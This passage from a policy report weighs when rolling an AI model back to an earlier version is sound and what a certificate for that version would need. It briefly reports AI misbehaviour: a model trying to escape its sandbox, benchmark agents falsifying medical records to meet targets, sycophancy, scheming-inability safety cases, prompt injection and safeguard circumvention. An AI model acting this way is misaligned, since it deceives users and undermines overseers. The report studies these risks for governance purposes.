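After a company restores an old version and the service around it, a regulator could reasonably ask why the company believes that version is acceptable. Few existing rules require the company to have an answer, because most govern the release of new models and a rollback doesn't release one.

### Plans for withdrawing a model

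The response plan by O'Brien and colleagues lets a company withdraw earlier versions as well as the current one, and it also covers what should replace a withdrawn model. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company keeps the model running for a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem. This makes sense if the older model is worse at designing pathogens.

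In another example, attackers get past a model's safety filters faster than the company can repair them. The company withdraws the model completely, and its safety-critical customers switch to less capable systems or human operators. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on such fallbacks in contracts beforehand. They caution that in some fields it may be safer to limit the use of AI than to rely on a fallback.

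The plan's strictest measures include a moratorium, under which a model cannot return to service until independent reviewers approve it. A company could apply the same condition to an earlier version. However, the plan is not binding and covers only models whose developers control access to them.

O'Brien and colleagues also quote NIST guidance for developers who intend to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. Replacing a faulty version with an older one would be a way of superseding it. But the quoted guidance applies the test of intended use to the version the company is removing, and the company would have to choose to apply it to the older one too.

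### The EU's safe reference models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones. Companies can show they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice and following its chapter on safety and security, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

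The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, called a safe reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model might be a safe reference for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or the company has completed a full risk assessment, found the systemic risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
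- The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for any model the company developed itself.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

The company then has to show that the second model is similar:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the second model could cause the harm.
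- The second model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

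It must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the second model qualifies, the company can skip several duties that involve outsiders.

| Usual duty | When a similarly safe or safer model is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment | If it qualifies for the risk in question |
| Give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards | If it qualifies for the risk in question |
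| Send the AI Office a new report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | If it qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | If it qualifies as similarly safe or safer |

The company still has to monitor the model and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or carry out the duties it skipped.

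### Applying the rule to a rollback

The rule helps a company clear a new model, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one, that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, but in a rollback the company wants to clear the old model.

A model can meet the first condition for a safe reference model by age alone. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored and HH, the sycophantic update it had just withdrawn, would both qualify under this condition without any assessment, because both were on the market before July 2025. OpenAI could exclude HH only under the condition about other reasonable grounds, and only if it considered sycophancy a systemic risk. The Code lists public mental health among the risks that companies should consider. But it defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, which does not clearly cover a model that flatters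 its users.

A company could instead treat the newer version as the reference and try to show that the old one is similarly safe. The old version would often pass the benchmark comparison, because older models tend to be less capable. But less capable models can have worse tendencies. Opus 4.7, for example, tried to break out of its sandbox more often than the later Opus 4.8. Anthropic knows about this difference and would have to consider whether it materially raises a systemic risk, while a company that had never run such a test would not know of any difference to consider. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but a company that tests less thoroughly will still find the comparison easier to pass.

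The comparison is also least useful when the company is withdrawing the newer version because of a fault. If its systemic risks are unacceptable, the newer version cannot be a safe reference. If it is being withdrawn for another fault, it may still qualify, but the comparison provides no evidence about that fault.

The more similar a new version is to the old one, the stronger the case for releasing it without a full set of tests. But that similarity also weakens the case for falling back on the old version if the new one fails.

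### The Code's other requirements

The Code's general rule on acceptable risk is more relevant to a rollback. A signatory may make a model available only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. The Code does not specify what should replace a withdrawn model, but the same rule applies to the replacement if it is also a model with systemic risk.

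A company may not need a new assessment for every rollback. Its report to the AI Office must describe each version it offers or plans to offer, including how their risks and safeguards differ, but the company does not have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. If the report covers the old version and its reasoning still holds, the company can presumably switch back at once.

That reasoning may no longer hold if the old version would now have new tools or uses, if testing methods have improved, or if a similar model has been involved in a serious incident. The company then has to update its report. If the update is needed because the company is deliberately changing a model that people can already use, it must finish updating the report and complete a full risk assessment before making the change. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks, while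 OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore GPT-4o. To be able to revert that quickly, a company would have to keep the assessment of its fallback version up to date.

Signatories must also submit a first report on a serious incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if it involves a death and 15 if it seriously harms someone's physical or mental health. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Resolving it requires them to remedy the harm if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so reverting to an unassessed version would not be enough. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, must include a root cause analysis, which could show that the old version has the same fault.

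### The Code's legal force in late 2026

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, so it has to show compliance another way.

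The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a recent amendment, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but left that date unchanged, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

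According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the EU's rules become enforceable in August 2027 for models already on the market, a year later than for new ones. In December 2026, a company that falls back on a model from before August 2025 may therefore be using one that the AI Office cannot yet act against. If such a model is old enough, it can also become a safe reference without an assessment, although its developer originally tested it with older methods.

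### A fallback clause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to have a rule about what would replace a dangerous model. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set capability thresholds beyond which a model needed stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

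If a model needed the stronger safeguards and Anthropic could not introduce them immediately, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as using a less capable model for a particular subject. If these did not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. The original could return once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic expected such replacements to be rare.

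Unlike most such rules, the clause set a standard that the replacement had to meet, but the standard covered only dangerous capabilities. A model could be well below the threshold for weapons and still encourage a user to stop taking medication.

The policy also required a new comprehensive assessment, even of an existing model, after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. An archived model's weights stay the same, but its capability assessment can become outdated because people may have found ways to make the model do things that its original testers could not.

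Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the policy's section on restricting deployment, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July, has no clause replacing it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not introduce adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

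This is a better argument against pausing research than against temporarily replacing a model the public uses. Anthropic could keep studying the withdrawn model while its customers used an older one. But it would probably lose some customers to competitors, and the revenue from them helps pay for its research.

Version 3.4 does not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing a model, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to improve safety. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly available models. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an extra analysis. Bringing back a retired model would not normally require this analysis, so the public might wait months for an account of that model's risks.

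### OpenAI, Google and US law

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out defences for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release.

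OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU Code, which commits them, regardless of their own policies, to withdrawing or restricting a model in the EU when its systemic risks are unacceptable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. An old version that a company puts back unchanged does not obviously fit either description. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, what it requires for a fallback version also depends on what those frameworks say. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, so the clause's removal from its main policy does not settle what it has promised under California law.

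US medical device law offers a model for planning changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a device, including one that uses AI, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer could propose a plan that includes returning to the previous version, along with the tests that version would have to pass first.

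### How far the rules cover the three claims

The EU Code partly supports the identity claim, one of the three behind "known good" (the others are absence of the regression and acceptability). Signatories must give the AI Office the system prompt, keep records of how the model fits into the surrounding software, and maintain a registry of everywhere they store unreleased weights. This information would help engineers find and rebuild an old service, but the Code does not require signatories to check that the restored weights match those evaluators tested.

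It also does not explicitly require a company, before reverting, to replay the conversations that went wrong. The root-cause analysis may lead the company to do so, but that analysis is not due until after the company has resolved the incident.

The Code's requirement that risk be acceptable covers only systemic risks, and Anthropic's policy is similarly limited to catastrophic ones. The pharmacy assistant that recommended adult doses for small children when answering in Portuguese would probably pass both. If a child came to serious harm, the company that built the underlying model might have to report the harm to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

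## When is reverting a sound containment step?

A company that finds a serious fault in an update has to act within hours, usually before anyone has properly assessed the old version. To restore version A, the pharmacy's engineers didn't need proof that it was acceptable, only good reason to expect that running it would do less harm than anything else they could do until they had a repair.

Reverting is a sound containment step when it is expected to cause less total harm until a repair is ready than any alternative would. This is a weaker claim than "known good", because it only compares the old version with the other options and only holds until the repair is ready. It can still be hard to support, since the options include turning the service off.

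### Harm per day

Suppose the faulty update does 100 units of harm a day. Shutting the service down costs 60, because customers lose help they relied on. Reverting brings back older faults that the update had fixed, which costs 10. If there is a probability *q* that the old version has the new flaw too, and the flaw is equally harmful there, reverting costs

10 + 100q

units a day. With a 30% chance, the earlier figure for a version that had passed a moderately good test, this comes to 40, and reverting is clearly best. With a 51% chance, the figure for a version nobody had tested, it comes to 61, and shutting down wins narrowly.

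Reverting is better than leaving the update in place unless *q* is above 90%. A company that never considers shutting the model down will therefore nearly always conclude that it should revert.

The severity of the fault matters as much as *q*. If the update does *H* units of harm a day, shutdown costs *S* and lost fixes cost *L*, reverting beats shutdown when

q < (S − L)/H

With the numbers above, the limit is 50%. If the flaw is twice as harmful, the limit falls to 25%, and the company should shut down even at a 30% chance. If the flaw is half as harmful, shutting down does more harm than leaving the update in place, and reverting is better than either option at both 30% and 51%.

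Repair time doesn't affect which option is better if each costs the same every day, but real costs change. If the cost of a shutdown rises by 5 units a day as customers leave, then at a 51% chance shutdown is better for a one-day repair (60 units against 61) and reverting is better for a two-day repair (122 against 125). A one-off cost has a similar effect. If switching versions costs 30 units in disruption, then at a 30% chance shutdown is better for a one-day repair (60 against 70) and reverting is better for a three-day repair (150 against 180).

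These calculations leave out unnoticed faults. Suppose the Portuguese dosing fault does 25 units of harm a day. Both versions have it, so it adds 25 to the expected harm of each and does not affect the choice between them, but turning the assistant off avoids it. At a 30% chance of the new flaw, the expected harm of restoring A would then be 65, and shutdown would be better. A company therefore needs to estimate the old version's total harm before ruling out a shutdown.

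Testing the old version immediately after reverting can reduce the expected loss. Suppose the company reverts at once, with a 51% chance that the old version also has the flaw, and spends six hours replaying the prompts that failed. The expected loss over those hours is about 15 units. If the test reliably detects the flaw, the company then keeps the old version if it is clean, losing 10 units a day, or shuts down if it is not, losing 60 units a day. Over two days, the expected loss is about 77 units, compared with 120 for shutting down throughout and 122 for reverting without a test.

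### The other options

A company can keep the update and patch the prompt or filters around it. In the example, at a 30% chance, a patch has to stop more than 60% of the harm to beat reverting. Some patches do far better. In prompt injection, attackers hijack a web-browsing agent by hiding instructions in a page. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests, these attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The rate for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 was 50.7% without safeguards, so reverting to it would have made the problem worse. Filters work better against these attacks than against flattery, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary politeness.

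Restricting the service can be less disruptive still if the staff know where the fault lies. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, describes measures that Google's engineers prepare before an outage, such as blocking a harmful request or isolating the users who trigger a bug. The pharmacy could have its assistant refuse every question about doses and give customers a pharmacist's telephone number. Mace warns that staff must understand roughly what kind of failure they have. If a new release is causing errors in one location, moving users elsewhere helps only until the release arrives there too.

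A company can also revert to the old model for some requests and keep the update for the rest. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to identify the 10% of requests whose answers an update was most likely to have made worse, and sent those to the old model. For one pair of Llama models on a programming test, this caught 30.8% of the newly wrong answers but did not improve overall accuracy, because the old model gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one had answered correctly. Only one of the three cases they examined in detail showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a test with 164 problems.

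Switching to a model of different lineage, with its own base model and training data, lowers the chance of an inherited flaw. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a March 2020 outage that taught Google the value of such variety in its network equipment. A change in traffic triggered an undiscovered bug in a device used across the network, but important traffic got through because Google had other network backbones to carry it. A model from another company could be a similar backup, but the pharmacy's staff would have little experience with it, and their prompts might not suit it.

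Shutting down a model does little harm at a pharmacy whose customers can telephone instead, but it can do serious harm at a service that people rely on in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues, who would also let a company pull earlier versions, list harm to the company among the disincentives to correcting a deployed model. A manager who counts the company's lost revenue but not the harm to customers from wrong doses will overstate the case against shutting down.

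With invented but plausible figures, the pharmacy's options might compare like this:

| Option | Harm per day | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the update in place | 100 | Nobody limits the harm |
| Revert, version untested | 61 | 51% chance of the same flaw |
| Shut the assistant down | 60 | Customers telephone a pharmacist |
| Revert, version tested | 40 | 30% chance of the same flaw |
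| Patch the prompt or filters | 40 | The patch stops 60% of the harm |
| Switch to a different lineage | 35 | 10% chance of the same flaw, and 25 units for an unfamiliar model |
| Refuse questions about doses | 20 | This stops 95% of the harm, and the lost help costs 15 |

### What reverting takes away

The allowance of 10 units for lost fixes may be too low. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the standard way to count what an update changes. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the measure to language models and found negative flips throughout their updates. A rollback undoes both kinds of flip, so it also loses the items that the update fixed.

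The best recent measurements come from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a change only if it was statistically significant and the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the answers between versions at random to check the method, it almost never found a change. Read backwards, their results show what a rollback would lose and regain:

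| Rollback | Test | Questions answered reliably worse | Questions answered reliably better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 | Knowledge | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 | Following instructions | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | 6.7% | 13.3% |

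GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on tests of mathematics and instruction following. Reverting to GPT-5.5 would still have lost correct answers to 9.0% of the mathematics questions and 6.7% of the instruction-following questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so the rates for everyday questions are probably lower.

Average scores hide most of this movement. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3 on 2,000 questions, but reliably improved on 11.0% of them and got worse on 10.3%. It got worse in physics and improved in economics, law and psychology, so a company that reverted to help its physics students would have given its law students worse answers. Comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the reliable changes, so replaying each saved prompt once is a poor way to find out what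 a rollback will make worse.

A newer model version can also be more or less safe than the one before it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks with targets that gave them a reason to break rules. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, and it could edit the medical records. GPT-5.1 committed serious violations in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, so reverting to GPT-5.1 would have reduced violations. Gemini 3.0 Pro committed them in 55.6% of runs and its successor in 43.8%, although that difference could be due to chance. Across nine model families, the rate fell in five and rose in four.

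Whether reverting makes a model safer can depend on the kind of input. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that harmful prompts containing images succeeded more often against newer GPT models than older ones, while text-only harmful prompts succeeded slightly less often. Reverting would have made the prompts with images less successful but the text-only prompts slightly more so.

An older version is often weaker against deliberate attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, found its previous models highly vulnerable to them, and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. Rolling back from GPT-5.6 would give up that protection. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as long to get around the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse, though they eventually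 defeated every system they tested. If losing this kind of protection raised the loss from missing fixes from 10 units to 40, the total loss from reverting would be 70 units at a 30% chance, and shutdown would be better.

### People who depend on one version

Businesses build software that depends on how a model behaves, so any change of version can break it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of several Claude models on programming tasks. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A person would notice and adjust, but a program that expects a fixed format may stop working.

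How much a rollback helps a business can depend on how strictly its software parses the model's answers. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring allowed small differences in format. Reverting would have helped a customer whose software requires an exact format, while one whose software accepts small differences would have gained almost nothing on average and would still have had to adapt to the change.

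Prompts also come to depend on the model version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested models on judging how well documents answered search queries. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of the judgements from right to wrong. With a more structured prompt, the same move turned 11.5% from right to wrong. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% from right to wrong, while reverting turned 21.8%.

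The longer an update has been in service, the more harm a rollback will probably do through lost fixes and broken software. Two days after an update, most customers' software still suits the old version, and a rollback restores what they had. Six months later, many customers have rewritten their prompts for the new version, and others joined after the update and have never used the old one.

### The case for reverting at once

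Speed is the best argument for an immediate rollback. Mace judges a response by how soon staff stop the harm, because finding the cause takes an unpredictable amount of time and users suffer in the meantime. Google Cloud likewise calls the rollback a reliability engineer's fire extinguisher. In the example, watching the faulty update for two days leads to a loss of 200 units. Reverting immediately and leaving the old version untested for those two days leads to a loss of 122, even at a 51% chance that it has the same flaw.

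Staff also know how to run the old version and which complaints to expect, whereas a hurried patch or another company's model could fail in ways they have never seen. And because the old version recently served everyone, returning to it should not expose users to much more harm than they experienced before the update.

That last point is reassuring only about harm that people noticed, and many users who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery may not have seen it as harmful. Returning to an earlier level of harm is good if that level was low.

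A rollback can also go wrong. Mace writes that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and discover otherwise during an outage. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, describes an outage prolonged by a flawed rollback procedure that nobody had tested. During a YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers shed traffic by a risky method that caused further failures. Walcer and colleagues concluded that the risk of a remedy should match the severity of the problem. A company can revert at the first sign of serious harm if it has rehearsed its rollback. Otherwise, it should be more willing to restrict a feature first.

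### The case against reverting at once

The most serious objection is that a rollback makes people believe the problem is over. In the example, reverting to an untested version leads to a loss of 427 units if the repair takes a week, but about 5,500 if staff relax and it takes three months. Even with a 30% chance that the old version has the same flaw, running it for three months leads to a loss of 3,600 units, compared with 420 for a week's shutdown. A small loss of urgency can therefore matter more than the choice between reverting and shutting down.

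The company can guard against this by setting an end date for the rollback and requiring someone senior to approve and justify any extension. It can also tell users what it has not yet checked, which keeps some pressure on the company to finish the repair.

Another objection to reverting is that the earlier version may have the same flaw. This objection is strong if the company reverts without testing, but much weaker if it replays the failed prompts on the old version the same day. If the old version fails too, the company has lost a few hours and learned that the fault is older than the update. It can then restrict the service or shut it down.

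Finally, a rollback could slow the diagnosis, because users stop sending in examples and engineers can no longer watch the fault happen. But the company still has the faulty weights and can keep testing them privately. Leaving a fault in service does not guarantee a quick diagnosis either. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find Claude Code's memory bug while customers were still running into it. The risk of delay is greater for faults that depend on a user's stored notes or on conversations lasting many hours, which engineers may struggle to recreate. For those, the company could keep the faulty version running for a few staff who know what is wrong with it.

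## What would a certificate for an earlier version have to contain?

To keep a restored version in service after an emergency, or to have a version ready for the next emergency, a company needs evidence that the version is acceptable. It could set out that evidence in a certificate, a signed and dated document stating that one model version in one service is acceptable for named uses until a given date. Engineers in dangerous industries already write similar documents, called safety cases.

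### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

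For the pharmacy, the main claim might be that version A is acceptable for answering customers' questions about medicines. Nobody can test that directly, so the writer divides it into claims about separate hazards, such as "A does not advise customers to take a double dose". That is still too broad, so the writer replaces it with a claim about a test, such as "A gave no such advice in 10,000 test conversations", with the test results as evidence.

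Each step of the argument relies on an assumption. Dividing the main claim works only if the list of hazards is complete, and replacing a hazard with a test works only if the test conversations resemble real ones. "Nobody has tested the assistant in Portuguese" would have been a defeater for both steps. If someone had written that down in January, the pharmacy could have run the missing test or sent Portuguese speakers to a pharmacist.

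*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of argument to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he could steal the diamond but does not. In a deference argument, the head of a security company vouches for the diamond's safety, as trusted AI advisers might one day vouch for other AI systems.

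### Arguments from inability

Inability arguments look well suited to rollback because an older version is often less capable. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered capability tests sufficient to rule out certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, from the models of the time.

In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, a team of experts lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then designs safer tasks that require the same skills. The developers train the model to do these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. If it still fails, they have evidence that it cannot do the dangerous tasks either. They also have to argue that the experts are about as inventive as real attackers, and that the model will not gain the missing skills while it is in use.

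One such argument can cover many old versions at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Such evidence has had more time to accumulate for an old version than for a new one.

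Old test results can still make a version look weaker than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how long a cybersecurity task could be, in human working time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. If testers stopped an old version at the smaller limit and users can now afford the larger one, the company has to repeat the test. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the correction for an old version may be smaller.

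Inability arguments also cover only harm that requires skill. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers objected that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. Their examples include Knight Capital's failed software release and a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers.

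A less capable model is less useful to a poisoner but more likely to get a child's dose wrong. The pharmacy therefore needs evidence of how the old version behaves as well as what it cannot do.

### How airlines went back to an earlier version

Aviation regulators already have a way to order a return to earlier software. In 2025 an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll and was running software version L104. It told airlines that solar flares could disturb L104 but not earlier versions.

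According to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to replace L104 with the earlier version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight. The directive identifies both versions by part number and forbids airlines to reinstall L104. Aircraft could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a suitable workshop. ch-aviation (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. Airbus estimated about three hours of work for each, AeroMorning reported.

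The airlines could move this fast because L103+ was already a recognised version for these aircraft and Airbus had ruled out the new fault in it. EASA did not treat the return as permanent. In July 2026 it began accepting later computers too, if Airbus's instructions allowed them and they were not the affected type.

An AI company could copy the part numbers, the ban on reinstalling the faulty version and the limited permission for journeys to a workshop. The basis for trusting the old version would be harder to copy. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. A company certifying a language model has to rely much more on tests.

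### The certificate, item by item

The costs below are rough estimates for a small service such as the pharmacy's. The figure for an outside review comes from the review of DeepMind's safety case.

| Item | What it proves | What it costs | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and service | Which weights, prompts, settings, filters, tools and software the evidence covers | Hours, if the company kept records | Yes |
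| Permitted uses | Nothing alone, but it limits what the other items must prove | About a day of staff time | Yes |
| Hazards and tolerated rates | What "acceptable" means for this service | Several days of experts' time | Yes, though experts may disagree |
| Proof of identity | The restored files are the ones that testers used | Minutes | Yes, for whoever holds the files |
| Test for the new regression | Whether the old version or its predecessors have the same flaw, above a stated rate | Hours, and hundreds of dollars | Yes, once there are examples of the flaw |
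| Today's full test suite | Whether the old version meets current standards for known hazards | Days, or longer if it uses tools | Yes |
| Search for hidden flaws | Very little, although it makes some unknown flaws less likely | Weeks | Partly |
| Cause and lineage analysis | Whether the flaw came from something the versions share | Weeks, or months if it requires retraining | Partly |
| Staged return to service | Whether the whole service works for current users | Several days of slower recovery | Yes, for common faults that appear quickly |
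| Expiry and grounds for revocation | Nothing about the version, but they limit how long a mistake can last | Repeated tests | Yes |
| Independent signature | Someone outside the team has examined the evidence | Up to four person-months | Yes, with enough access |

### Defining what the certificate covers

Vague wording at the start can make the rest of a certificate impossible to check. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether its case covered only the model or also the model's tools and memory. They were unsure whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.

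The pharmacy's certificate should therefore list the exact prompt, filters and tools alongside the hash of the weights, and state which customers may ask about which medicines. If someone changes one of these, the certificate does not apply until someone else has checked whether the change matters.

Experts disagree about whether to set numerical limits for each hazard. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as aviation does. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit for cyberattacks, because converting test scores into a numerical risk would suggest more rigour than the methods can provide. They are right about cyberattacks, where the risk depends on who attacks and how. But the pharmacy can set a numerical limit for a particular kind of wrong dose, because it is much easier to count how often an assistant gives one.

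### Testing the old version again

The company should first run the test for the new regression on the version that failed. If the test can't find the flaw there, a clean result from the old version isn't evidence that the old version lacks it. The company should then test the old version and at least one of its predecessors. If the old version also has the flaw, as the restored GPT-4o did, the company will already know whether going back further would help.

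Next, the company runs every test it would give a new version today. The certificate has to record any failure, but a failure does not necessarily rule out the old version, because the company may be able to exclude the affected use.

An audit for hidden flaws adds less assurance than you might expect for its cost, but it is still worth doing for a model that handles medicines. If there is a 5% chance that the old version has a serious flaw nobody has thought of, a clean result from an audit with the 58% success rate described earlier lowers that chance to about 2%.

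The company may need to issue the certificate before it has traced the cause of the fault. It can then leave this item open if it states that the cause is unknown and lists what the old and faulty versions share. An open item is also a good reason to set an earlier expiry date.

### An invented certificate

By July the pharmacy knows that version A gives wrong children's doses in Portuguese. It wants to keep A for customers who write in English until a repaired version is ready. The assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, so a 90-day certificate would cover about 180,000.

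The pharmacy starts with the double-dose flaw that made it withdraw version B. Its pharmacists will tolerate this flaw in at most one of every 3,000 answers about missed doses. Customers ask about 20 such questions a day, or 1,800 over the life of the certificate, so even at the highest error rate the pharmacists will tolerate, the pharmacy would expect fewer than one bad answer.

Another model judges the test answers. To check the judge, a pharmacist mixes in 200 answers that are known to be dangerous, and the judge catches 190. The true detection rate could be slightly lower than this 95%, so the pharmacy assumes 90%. By the rule of three, it needs

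n = 3 / (0.9 × 1/3,000) = 10,000

varied test conversations without a dangerous answer. If each costs two cents to generate and judge, the test costs $200. The judge also wrongly flags about 1% of good answers, so a pharmacist has to read about 100 of them, which takes an afternoon.

The pharmacy runs a few hundred of the conversations on B, and the test detects the flaw. It then runs all 10,000 on A and on the version before A and finds no dangerous answers from either, which supports the claim that both stay within the tolerated rate.

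The pharmacy adds a language filter that sends customers who write in Portuguese to a pharmacist. The pharmacy tolerates one miss in 1,000 conversations and tests the filter on 3,000 typical Portuguese messages without a miss. About 20 customers a day write in Portuguese, so at the tolerated rate about two conversations would get past the filter in 90 days.

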